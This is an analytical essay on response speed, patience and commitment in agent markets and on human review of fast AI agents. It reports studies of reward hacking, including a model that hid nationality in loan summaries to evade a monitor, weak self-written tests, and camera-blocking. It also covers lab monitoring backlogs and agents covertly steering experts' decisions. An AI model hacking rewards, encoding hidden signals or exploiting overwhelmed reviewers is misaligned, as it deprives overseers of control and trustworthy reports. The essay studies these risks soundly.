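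Bansal and colleagues found that every model they tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received. Customers' agents chose it between 60% and 100% of the time, and rarely chose the third. Responding first generally gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although this fell to 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 chose contractors. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first proposal. A business in such a market gains more by answering faster than by improving its offer.

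This habit may also hurt customers. When agents received 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list makes poor early proposals more likely, and that the agents then accept them.

The order in which proposals arrived mattered much more than the order in which businesses were listed. The strongest models chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, wherever they appeared in the search results. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) found something similar with newer models. It showed 28 models hotel rooms side by side, and 23 responded to the rooms' features, while five small or weak ones chose the first-listed room at least 88% of the time. *PriceBench* did not test offers that arrive one after another, but the results suggest that a buyer could remove much of the advantage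 of speed by collecting proposals and comparing them together.

Early offers can affect later offers and prices even if nobody accepts them immediately. In the trading experiments of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the opening offer influenced later offers from both buyers and sellers. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), higher opening prices from the seller generally led to higher final prices, and the average price was lower when the buyer made the first offer.

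A slow party leads only in dealings that are still open when its choice becomes known. In the Magentic market, a low price that a slow business never changes can't influence a customer who has already paid. Traders race for a quoted price for the same reason, since only one of them can take it.

### What gives a slow choice its force

The faster side also has to see the slower side's choice. If the fast seller could not observe its slower rival's price, it would not respond to an increase, and both sellers would return to 0.667.

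When one side's gain is the other's loss, a side can be worse off if the other can see its choices. A company that inspects its boxes every second Monday lets the supplier send thin ones on other days. It could instead announce that it inspects one delivery in fourteen and choose the days at random. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites a general result by von Stengel and Zamir (2010) for two-player games. A leader that can commit to probabilities in this way does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which neither side could gain by changing only its own choice. The company should therefore announce its policy but keep the inspection dates secret.

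The choice has to last long enough that most dealings happen after the other side has responded. If sales are spread evenly over time and the fast seller updates twice for every slow update, the slow seller charges 0.690 instead of 0.714. If the fast seller updates daily and the slow one weekly, the slow seller charges 0.707, so daily updates are enough to produce most of the effect.

Finally, the choice has to be hard to revise. Once the fast seller has settled on 0.679, the slow one could earn slightly more by cutting its price from 0.714 to 0.670. If it could do so at any moment, the fast seller would have no reason to treat 0.714 as fixed, and competition would bring both prices back to 0.667. Retailers that set prices weekly can't easily make such cuts, because faster pricing might require new software and changes to how they manage marketing and stock.

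Being slow to respond does not by itself give a party the advantage. The packaging company's board revises its procurement policy only once a year, which would give it an advantage over suppliers that know the policy and can't get around it. But if the purchasing manager can grant an exception over the phone, suppliers have little reason to adapt to the policy and will bargain with the manager instead.

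## Can parties with different patience or planning horizons cooperate?

A company's purchasing manager may have to keep within this quarter's budget, while a supplier may care more about the next five years. Because of that difference, both can gain from a deal in which the company pays less this quarter and more afterwards. The manager saves money when it matters most, and the supplier earns more in total. But the deal fails if the manager takes the discount and then switches to another supplier.

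Parties with different patience can cooperate through what economists call intertemporal trade, in which the impatient party gains first and the patient party later. In *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, Lehrer and Pauzner (1999) studied this in repeated games between two players with different discount factors. If the discount factors are equal, delaying a gain reduces its value by the same proportion for both players, so trading across time adds nothing to what they could get by mixing the outcomes of a single round. If the discount factors differ, both players can do better than any such mixture. But Lehrer and Pauzner also proved that many trades that would benefit both players cannot last, no matter how patient the players are.

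### A trade that enforces itself

In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023) had two players try to coordinate on one of two outcomes in each round. One gave the first player 6 points and the second player 1, and the other did the reverse. If the players failed to coordinate, both got 0.

Suppose the impatient player has a discount factor of 0.3 and the patient one 0.9. In an endless game, a player with discount factor δ puts a share (1 − δ)δᵗ⁻¹ of the total weight on round t.

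| Round | Weight for the impatient player | Weight for the patient player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.210 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.081 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.073 |

The pair's combined value is highest if the 6 always goes to the player who gives that round more weight. The impatient player should therefore get it for two rounds, and the patient player for ever after. Their average payoffs, each weighted by the player's own discount factor, are

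impatient: 6 × 0.91 + 1 × 0.09 = 5.55

patient: 1 × 0.19 + 6 × 0.81 = 5.05.

The two players' averages sum to 10.6. Players with equal discount factors can never get a combined average above 7, because each round's 7 points carry the same weight for both, whoever gets the 6. The trade also beats taking turns, which would give the impatient player an average of 4.85 and the patient player 3.37 if the impatient player went first.

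Agranov and colleagues recruited 204 participants at Princeton. To create the discount factors, the computer stopped each player's earnings with probability 1 − δ after each round, where δ was that player's discount factor. A player with a discount factor of 0.3 earned points for 1.4 rounds on average, and one with 0.9 for ten. Before each game, the two players could discuss a plan by text chat. They then played at least 12 rounds without knowing whether their earnings had stopped. The table shows what pairs did in the last five of their ten games.

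| Discount factors | Took turns | Traded across time | Did something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 53% | 19% | 28% |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 39% | 22% | 39% |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 1% | 93% | 6% |

When both players had a discount factor of 0.3, each badly wanted the payoff of 6 in the first round because there was a 70% chance that their earnings would stop after that round. One conversation in ten ended without an agreement. When one player's discount factor was raised to 0.4, over 99% of pairs reached an agreement, usually to let the less patient player have the first 6. These pairs also failed to coordinate less often.

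Most pairs with 0.4 and 0.3 still did not trade across time, probably because they had little to gain. The best trade gives the less patient player the 6 in the first round only. Compared with taking turns, this raises the pair's combined value by just 0.2 and lowers the less patient player's value from 4.85 to 4.5.

When the patient player had a 0.9 chance of continuing to earn after each round and the impatient player had a 0.3 chance, almost every pair planned a trade. Of these plans, 30% gave the impatient player the 6-point payoff for the first two rounds and 69% for the first three. The third round was a gift that cost the patient player 4.05 points on average, or about 30 cents. It was worth 3 cents to the impatient player, who had only a 9% chance of still earning by then.

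This trade is largely self-enforcing because both outcomes are equilibria of the single round. A player due to get 1 would get 0 by refusing, so neither player gains by breaking the plan in any round, even without a threat of later punishment. The patient player takes some risk because the impatient one could keep insisting on the 6 after the agreed rounds. Agranov and colleagues saw no one break an agreed trade in this treatment, although by the fourth round an impatient player had less than a 3% chance of still earning and would have lost almost nothing in expected earnings by spoiling the deal.

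The experiment does not show whether pairs would find such trades without talking first. It also made players impatient by making them likely to stop earning, whereas a supplier that is impatient because it is short of cash will still be in business when its turn comes to give something up.

### Trades that collapse

The packaging company and its supplier face a harder problem because their weekly deals are a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0.

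Suppose the supplier needs cash and has a weekly discount factor of 0.9, while the company's is 0.99. They agree that for 20 weeks the company will pay promptly for thin boxes, so that the supplier gets 5 and the company 0. After that, the supplier will send sound boxes and accept late payment, which reverses the payoffs. At the start, the plan is worth a discounted average of 4.39 a week to the supplier and 4.09 to the company, compared with 3 each from honest dealing.

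In week 21, however, the supplier would get 0 in every remaining week by keeping to the deal. It can get at least 1 a week by sending thin boxes, whatever the company does, so it has no reason to keep to the deal. More patience would not help, because the rest of the deal is worth 0 to the supplier at any discount factor. A company that foresees this will not accept thin boxes in the first place.

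A trade can last only if, at every date, each party has more to gain from continuing than it could secure alone. Chen and Takahashi (2012) proved that sufficiently patient parties can sustain any trade that meets this condition, provided no two of them have equivalent interests over the whole game.

The company could meet this condition by paying late only every other week from week 21. The supplier then expects an average of at least 1.42 from continuing. Even in a week when the company pays promptly, sending thin boxes would be worth only 1.4 to the supplier, against 1.58 for staying honest. At the start, the revised plan is worth 4.56 to the supplier and 3.28 to the company. Their total falls from 8.48 to 7.84, still well above the 6 from ordinary honest dealing.

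Fujishige and Chen (2013) found that a longer time horizon generally increases what two players with unequal discount factors can achieve by trading across time. In *Intertemporal Hedging and Trade in Repeated Games with Recursive Utility* (Kochov and Song, 2023), a player's patience can vary with how much it consumes, and the resulting differences in patience also create opportunities for trade. A supplier may therefore be impatient while it is short of cash and patient a year later.

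### When one party plans further ahead

A party can give future payoffs full weight and still not plan far enough ahead to consider them. In *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2018), every simulated player had a discount factor of 1, which separates the effect of the planning horizon from that of patience.

The players took part in a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and sends any share of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee returns as much as they like. If the investor sends everything and the trustee returns half, each ends the round with 30. If the investor sends nothing, they keep 20 and the trustee gets nothing. The simulated players planned zero, two or seven rounds ahead. They also differed in how much they disliked earning more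 than their partner and in how deeply they reasoned about their partner's thinking.

Pairs who strongly disliked unequal outcomes ended up cooperating whether both players planned two or seven rounds ahead. But cooperation grew more slowly in pairs that planned two rounds ahead, and they earned significantly less over the whole game. Trustees who planned far ahead often returned more than a fair share at first to encourage larger investments. More selfish trustees who planned only two rounds ahead started exploiting the investor too early, and so built less trust.

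Planning further ahead also made deception easier. Hula and colleagues paired an investor who reasoned well about the trustee's motives but planned only two rounds ahead with a fairly selfish trustee who planned seven. The trustee exploited the investor for almost the whole game. People who deal with a machine that plans further ahead than they do may be similarly vulnerable, even if they understand its aims.

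When the trustee was short-sighted, however, investors who planned seven rounds ahead gained no advantage over those who planned two, and their choices were hard to tell apart. Data from 195 human pairs fit this pattern. Investors appeared to plan fewer rounds ahead with trustees who had borderline personality disorder, which can make behaviour erratic, than with anonymous trustees in a healthy control group.

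These results depend on every player in the model assuming that its partner plans exactly as far ahead as it does, and never learning otherwise. That is doubtful for people and machines. An investor who noticed the trustee's longer horizon might protect itself by investing less in the later rounds.

### How patient are language models?

Anyone who makes a deal with an AI agent, or lets one make deals for them, needs to know how much weight it gives to the future. Researchers have tried to measure this in several experiments by asking language models to choose between money now and more money later.

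*EconEvals* (2025) had 16 models choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. The models' choices implied annual interest rates from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or yearly discount factors from roughly 0.96 to 0.9. For most models, a single interest rate explained the model's choices well, and newer models were generally more consistent. Giving the user any of 36 names in the prompt made no significant difference.

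Larger changes to the question reveal much less stable preferences. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum, between $100,000 and $500,000, in ten years. Taking the $20,000 means turning down a return of at least 18% a year, so a model with any of the interest rates in *EconEvals* should always wait. When the prompt set no deadline, the share of choices for the later sum depended heavily on the order of the options for some models:

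| Model | Sooner sum listed first | Later sum listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |

*EconEvals* found an implied interest rate of 6.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the version before Sonnet 4.6. The experiment reversed the order of the options in half of its questions and asked the models to explain their reasoning. Both steps may have hidden or reduced the effect of order.

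Rios-Sialer and colleagues also set deadlines of one to five years, which only the six-month payment could meet. The strongest models chose that payment in 95% to 100% of cases. About half the time, a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, picked the payment that would arrive too late, mostly because it chose whichever option was listed first.

On a standard questionnaire, small Qwen3 models appeared several times more patient than people. By the questionnaire's usual formula, $100 due in 30 days was worth at least $87 to the models and about $72 to people. Yet when one of these models wrote out its reasoning, it chose $31 now over $620 in a week, citing immediate access to the money. It had earlier turned down $85, giving "potential inflation" as one reason.

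Other measurements of models' patience are also mixed. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and placed the models near the patient end. The models also showed less present bias, the extra weight on immediate payoffs that makes people's preferences reverse as a date approaches. But four models' answers implied a discount factor above 1, which would mean preferring $100 next year to $100 today. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices did not follow any consistent pattern of discounting.

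An agent's default patience is therefore a poor basis for a long-term deal, and it may not suit the person or company the agent acts for. Suppose the packaging company borrows at 20% a year, and its purchasing agent can pay $10,000 more today to save $11,000 in a year. An agent that discounts at 5% will accept, although the company would by then owe $12,000 on the $10,000 it borrowed.

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent which interest rate to use. When *EconEvals* included a rate in the prompt, the 15 models it tested made the right choice at least 94% of the time. Vaguer instructions work less reliably. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that two reasoning models chose later rewards when prompted to focus on the future, but only partly adapted their choices to different people and places.

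Developers may also be able to choose how patient a model is. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), further training precisely set a model's attitude to risk, but the experiment did not cover patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues directly changed the internal activity of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which multiplied the odds of a long-term choice by about 3.4. Stronger changes made the model's writing worse.

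### Giving the machine a short horizon

Another approach is to stop the machine from learning its own long-term strategies and leave judgements about the distant future to people. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this for reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by rewarding its actions. They are concerned about reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Hacks that take several steps are especially hard to spot, because each step may look harmless.

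Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

r(0) + δr(1) + δ²r(2) + …,

where r(0) is the reward for the current step and the other terms are rewards for later steps. An agent can therefore learn to do something now because it makes a later reward easier to get. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes the later terms and maximises

r(0) + A(0).

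A(0) is an overseer's judgement of how useful an action will be, made without seeing its results. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer. Careful approval need not slow the finished system down, because the overseer gives it during training. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the overseer could use a prediction market or a research project to judge an action.

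The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first, a small language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests that poor code could pass. Under MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on separate, more thorough tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, so the size of the gain may not carry over to normal use.

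The second task was to approve or reject loans without considering nationality. The model first summarised each application with the nationality left out, then made its decision from the summary alone. In the artificial data, an applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. When two teachers' applications were identical except for nationality, it described the Welsh teacher's finances favourably but stressed how little spare income the English teacher had. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged anything. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

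The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera with one box could push in both and collect two rewards. MONA's agent did not learn to block the camera, while agents trained over longer horizons did. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but at some intermediate horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

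MONA depends on keeping approval separate from results. In a variation of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summaries. The agent learned to signal nationality to the copy, and the reward hacking returned. MONA also doesn't prevent one-step hacks, such as flattering a user or persuading the overseer that a bad action is a good one. Developers therefore need to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

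A short horizon also changes how an agent responds to threats and promises. An agent trained only on its immediate reward has no reason to care about losing later gains, so a supplier could not deter it from cheating by threatening to end the relationship next month. Instead, the agent's overseer would have to withhold approval from cheating and approve of the early sacrifices that intertemporal trade requires from the patient party.

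The main drawback of MONA is that the agent cannot learn good strategies its overseer fails to recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues expect that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. In January 2025, they advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, because people could probably still find and fix reward hacking before it did serious harm. They expected MONA to become more useful once people could no longer catch reward hacking in time, and suggested using it earlier where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

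## What happens to human oversight when machines act faster than people can review?

In MONA, the overseer judges actions during training. But once a system is in use, it keeps acting while people review what it has already done. If the packaging company's manager can't read orders as fast as the agent places them, unread orders form a queue, and the delay before review depends on how busy the agent is.

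### Review as a queue

Suppose a monitoring program flags suspicious orders, and a reviewer can clear 10 flags an hour. If 11 arrive every hour, the backlog grows by 40 in a 40-hour week, and the last flag on Friday waits about four working hours. After ten such weeks, a new flag waits a full working week.

Delays become long even before the reviewer is overloaded, because flags sometimes arrive in clusters. If flags arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and the reviewer can clear μ an hour on average, the standard formula for the average time from a flag's arrival to its clearance is

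1 / (μ − λ),

provided that λ is less than μ and that review times also vary at random. For a reviewer who can clear ten an hour, this gives:

| Flags per hour | Share of time spent reviewing | Average time to clear a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours |
| 10 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

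A review takes six minutes on average, and the rest of the delay is waiting. If an agent's flags rise in proportion to its actions, a 10% increase in its pace raises the number of flags from 9 to 9.9 an hour. The average delay then grows from one hour to ten, and the number of unchecked actions becomes 11 times as large. Spare review capacity is therefore valuable. A second reviewer would cut the average delay from ten hours to about eight minutes.

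### From action to correction

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, want AI companies to report how long it takes to correct a problem. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides this "time-to-review-and-patch" into three lags: the time until a monitor flags the problem, the time from the flag to human review, and the time from review to the remedy.

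OpenAI reported an incident in which an agent contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. Instant detection would have saved at most 15 minutes, while halving the time between the start of the review and the stop would have saved 75. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's publications that reviewers should normally dismiss a false alarm or pause the agent within 30 minutes.

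The case is one of a series of voluntary disclosures that began in September 2026 with OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. A single case can't show how long correction usually takes. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that most human reviews occur within a week of the session, and within a few days during a model's early deployment.

Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, or one or two in every thousand, according to its report on measuring the pace of AI development. The company's risk report says that people review about 50 transcripts a week. From these figures, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review at most one transcript in a million on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Using OpenAI's March 2026 account of its monitoring, they estimate that people there review between one in 100,000 and one in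 10,000 coding sessions.

Most of Anthropic's 100,000 flags never reach a person, because software filters and summarises them first. But an incident could produce many flags that do need human attention, and Pistillo and colleagues imagine one that produces 5,000. At 50 reviews a week, clearing them would take 100 weeks, even if no other flags arrived. If ordinary work took up 40 of those weekly reviews, it would take 500 weeks.

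In practice, the delay would probably be shorter. People at Anthropic review 50 transcripts a week, but they may be able to review far more in an emergency. Many flags from one incident would also have the same cause, so a reviewer who understood a few might be able to resolve hundreds together. But to clear 5,000 individually within a week, the team would have to work 100 times faster than usual. Stopping the agents has to come before working through the backlog, since they could meanwhile do more damage and trigger more flags.

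### The cost of waiting for people

Human review also delays work that has nothing wrong with it, and this cost rises as machines get faster. In 1967, the computer scientist Gene Amdahl made the underlying argument about computers with many processors. If machines do a share p of a process and become s times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

times faster. This is Amdahl's law. Suppose a software update needs 36 hours of programming and four hours of human review, so that p is 0.9.

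| Speed of programming | Programming time | Total with review | Review's share | Speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 36 hours | 40 hours | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 3.6 hours | 7.6 hours | 53% | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 22 minutes | 4.4 hours | 92% | 12 times |

However fast the programming becomes, the review keeps the update from taking less than four hours. It may catch as many faults as before, but a manager who once gained little by skipping it can now finish updates 12 times faster without it. Competition adds to the temptation to skip it. Pistillo and colleagues point out that AI companies expect an early lead in automating their research to last.

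Anthropic's staff already face this problem. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many employees now build tools that show what the agents are doing.

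According to the study, as quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, Claude sessions are "around 80% idly waiting for human input". If that means 80% of a session's length, making Claude ten times faster would shorten the session by only 18%, while removing the waits would make it five times as fast. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes the figure as 80% of session delays, which would make waiting a smaller part of the session. In either case, the waiting covers more than safety review, since an agent may just need its next instruction. An idle session also matters little if the employee is busy with another one.

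There is still pressure to remove human steps. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems is speeding up its work. Laboratories have already handed some functions largely to AI, including review, while people still make the most consequential decisions.

### When people can't follow, and when they can't keep up

*RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Relic, a system in which AI agents develop software together and turn recurring problems into rules for the team. The paper separates two reasons why people fail to oversee fast agents. In the first, which the paper calls representation mismatch, a person may be unable to understand the state of the work from the agents' records of tasks, tests and rules. In the second, temporal mismatch, the person understands the situation but decides too slowly to affect what the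 agents do.

The researchers compared two interfaces, each with an AI secretary that helped a person deal with the other agents. In one, the person still had to interpret many of the agents' internal records. In the other, the secretary summarised the work, raised only matters that needed human judgement, and supplied evidence on request. Four members of the author team who had not helped design Relic or the interfaces tried both and consistently found the second easier to follow.

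The agents kept working while the testers read and thought, and sometimes another agent with enough authority settled a matter before the tester had answered. The testers could pause the agents, but pausing for every important decision would slow the whole organisation to human speed.

Four colleagues trying out an interface can't show how often reviewers lack information or lack time, and Relic's main experiment did not test human oversight. The distinction is still useful because a company can check which problem it has by giving reviewers a frozen past case and as long as they want to judge it. If they still judge it wrongly, they need better information. If they judge it correctly but take longer than the live case allowed, a clearer display will help only a little. The agents then have to wait for some decisions, or people have to make fewer of them.

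Du and colleagues warn that summaries can also hide important disagreements from the person in charge if the filtering is too aggressive. A secretary may make the work easier to follow by leaving out a report that should have worried that person.

### Approval without attention

Laws such as the EU AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems, but according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), there is a gap where agents take many steps on their own. Having a person approve every step may not provide much oversight either, because reviewers may approve requests without thinking about them even when they have the information and time to consider them.

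*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on why human oversight of AI agents weakens. Users who repeatedly approve an agent's requests develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention. People also tend to accept automated suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, and to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Experienced programmers take shortcuts when they supervise coding agents, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

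Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight itself makes people worse at overseeing. Someone who mostly approves a machine's work gets less practice doing it and loses track of the details, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. Much of the evidence comes from older forms of automation, chatbots, and programmers' own accounts. It supports the explanation better than any estimate of how often people approve agents' mistakes.

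Pistillo and colleagues cite a more direct test, in which Anthropic researchers studied how AI agents influence experts' research decisions. The researchers secretly assigned each agent an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. The 86% figure overstates the agents' influence, because people would have chosen some of those options anyway. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also acknowledged that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

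Rubber-stamping can make a company's review times look excellent. A reviewer who approves every flag in five seconds can clear 720 an hour, so any measure of speed needs a measure of accuracy beside it. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting known flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. American airport security does something similar by adding fake images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo Research has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors in this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review the flags. Such tests probably overstate reviewers' accuracy, since people behave differently when they suspect a test.

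### Using review time well

One remedy that Du and colleagues suggest is to make agents wait for approval only when an action is irreversible. Reviewing 1,000 actions a day at five minutes each would take 83 hours, but if only ten are irreversible, reviewing those would take 50 minutes. The reviewer may also pay more attention to ten unusual requests than to 1,000 routine ones.

This requires someone to decide correctly which actions are irreversible, and an action can become irreversible over time. The packaging company can cancel an order only until the supplier ships it. If suppliers ship after six hours, a manager who checks once a day will often be too late, so the agent should treat those orders as irreversible. Many small actions can also be harder to undo than one. The manager could easily cancel a single order, but perhaps not 1,000 before the lorries leave.

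While an action is on hold, the agent can continue with work that doesn't depend on it. Suppose the agent has ten hours of work left, six of which the held action does not affect, and the reviewer answers after five hours. If the agent stops completely, it finishes after 15 hours. If it uses the wait for unaffected work, it finishes after ten, as if there had been no review. In general, with a review delay of T hours, I hours of independent work and D hours of dependent work, the agent finishes after

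max(T, I) + D

hours, provided the reviewer approves. A delay of eight hours would mean finishing after 12 hours instead of 18. Review costs no time at all as long as the agent has enough independent work to fill the wait.

It is hard to know which work is independent of a held action. Du and colleagues describe a case in which one coding agent changes an interface, the agreed way for two parts of a program to exchange data, while another keeps building on the old version. Both make progress, but the combined program breaks. An agent that misjudges what depends on the held action can waste hours of work in the same way.

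Letting an agent continue is also the wrong policy when the reviewer distrusts the agent itself, not just one of its actions. Pistillo and colleagues note that monitors that block actions generally do so one at a time and leave the agent running. If a flag suggests that an agent is pursuing a goal it should not have, the company should stop everything the agent is doing until someone has investigated.

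Reviewers can save time by handling similar requests together. Suppose a manager needs ten minutes to recall the background to an order and two minutes to decide on it. Reviewing 20 similar orders separately takes four hours, while reviewing them in one session takes 50 minutes. However, the first order may wait all day, and a long list of similar requests makes it tempting to approve them all. Batching therefore suits low-risk decisions that can wait. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding deliberate interruptions that make them think.

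Automated first review saves far more human time than the other remedies. At Anthropic, people review about one in 2,000 flags. But safety then depends on what the software discards, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch. People can check the software by reading a random sample of the flags it discards, although this also takes time. If 1% of the discarded flags were serious, a sample of 50 would have only a 40% chance of including one. A 95% chance would require a sample of about 300, which would take six weeks at Anthropic's current rate of human review.

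Automated review works best when a computer can check the result without anyone following the work. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the agents generated text that would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read. A computer verified the proof, so nobody had to read all that text to trust it. That check covers only the mathematics, not anything else the agents may have done.

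### Agents that can wait

Many agents do work where a delay of a few minutes hardly matters. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers of 86 agents in production or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. Of the 53 developers who answered a question about speed, 66% allowed response times of minutes or longer. In 15 of the 20 interview cases, the agent could work in the background, and some teams processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. The other five, including telephone-style voice agents, needed to respond in real time.

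Teams told researchers that even agents that took minutes were about ten times faster than people. One such agent helped clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval. Short runs also made human checks practical, as 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Although these figures describe how long people will wait for an agent, rather than how long an agent can wait for a reviewer, they suggest that there is often time for review. If an agent takes three minutes to do a job that took a person 30, adding a ten-minute review still makes the job more than twice as fast as before, but a ten-hour review queue would make it slower than having no agent.

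Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks, and the figures may understate how long agents now run between checks. The data also come from businesses that mostly compare an agent with the person who used to do the job. A hospital can add a ten-minute review and still finish its paperwork sooner than before, but an AI laboratory that compares itself with a faster rival has a stronger reason to cut that review.

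## When does binding oneself in advance help a slower party?

An AI laboratory that expects to be tempted to cut human review next year can act now to make the cut harder, for example by giving an outside board the power to veto it. This is a *commitment device*, an arrangement that removes or penalises some of one's own later choices.

It can make sense for people to give up choices if they expect their preferences to change by the time they act, or if they want to influence what others do. The second reason matters most for a slow party, because it can settle its responses before a faster party acts.

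### Plans that people won't follow

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether people who choose their best plan today will still follow it later if everything turns out as they expected. In general, they will only if they discount the future at a constant rate. Otherwise, the relative weight they give to two dates changes as those dates approach.

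Suppose a task takes 6 points of effort tomorrow and brings a benefit of 8 the day after, and a person with present bias gives half weight to everything after the current day. Today, the plan is worth ½(−6 + 8) = +1. Tomorrow, the effort will count in full and the benefit will still count for half, so the task will be worth −6 + ½ × 8 = −2. The person will put it off, although they have learned nothing new.

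Strotz described two sensible responses. One is to precommit. An immediate fine for skipping the task would work if it were larger than 2, but a fine due a day later would have to be larger than 4, because it too would count for half. The other response is to choose the best plan that one will actually follow, which here means not counting on doing the task. People often pay to bind themselves. Strotz, for example, took his academic salary in twelve monthly parts instead of nine and gave up some interest.

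In a continuing relationship, a partner's reactions can do the work of a commitment device. Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008), in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, proved that whatever present-biased players can sustain in equilibrium, they can also sustain with threats that leave no conflict between a player's present and future wishes. Present bias still makes cooperation harder. If β is the extra weight on everything after today and δ the ordinary discount factor, the player compares a gain now with a steady stream of later payoffs as if the discount factor were

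βδ / (1 − δ + βδ).

In the packaging company's weekly deals, a supplier gains from staying honest if this figure is at least 0.5. If δ is 0.6 and the supplier has no present bias, it stays honest. If β is 0.5 and δ is still 0.6, the figure falls to 0.43 and the supplier cheats.

### Binding oneself to influence others

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000 for the house. With the forfeit, any higher price would cost the buyer over $21,000, so the buyer can truthfully refuse it. A seller who understands this can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

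Slowness can serve the same purpose. In another of Schelling's examples, a board authorises an agent to pay up to $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, arguing with the agent is pointless.

A slow party can also decide in advance how it will respond to events. Thin boxes were profitable for the supplier when the packaging company took 60 days to react. If the company sets its software to delay payment whenever a warehouse scale registers a light delivery, its reaction lag falls to one day and cheating is no longer profitable, even if the board still revises the policy only once a year.

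*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes an agent with irreversible instructions as a commitment device. The agent can be a lawyer, a salesperson or a program. Experiments with machine delegates test how people respond to such instructions.
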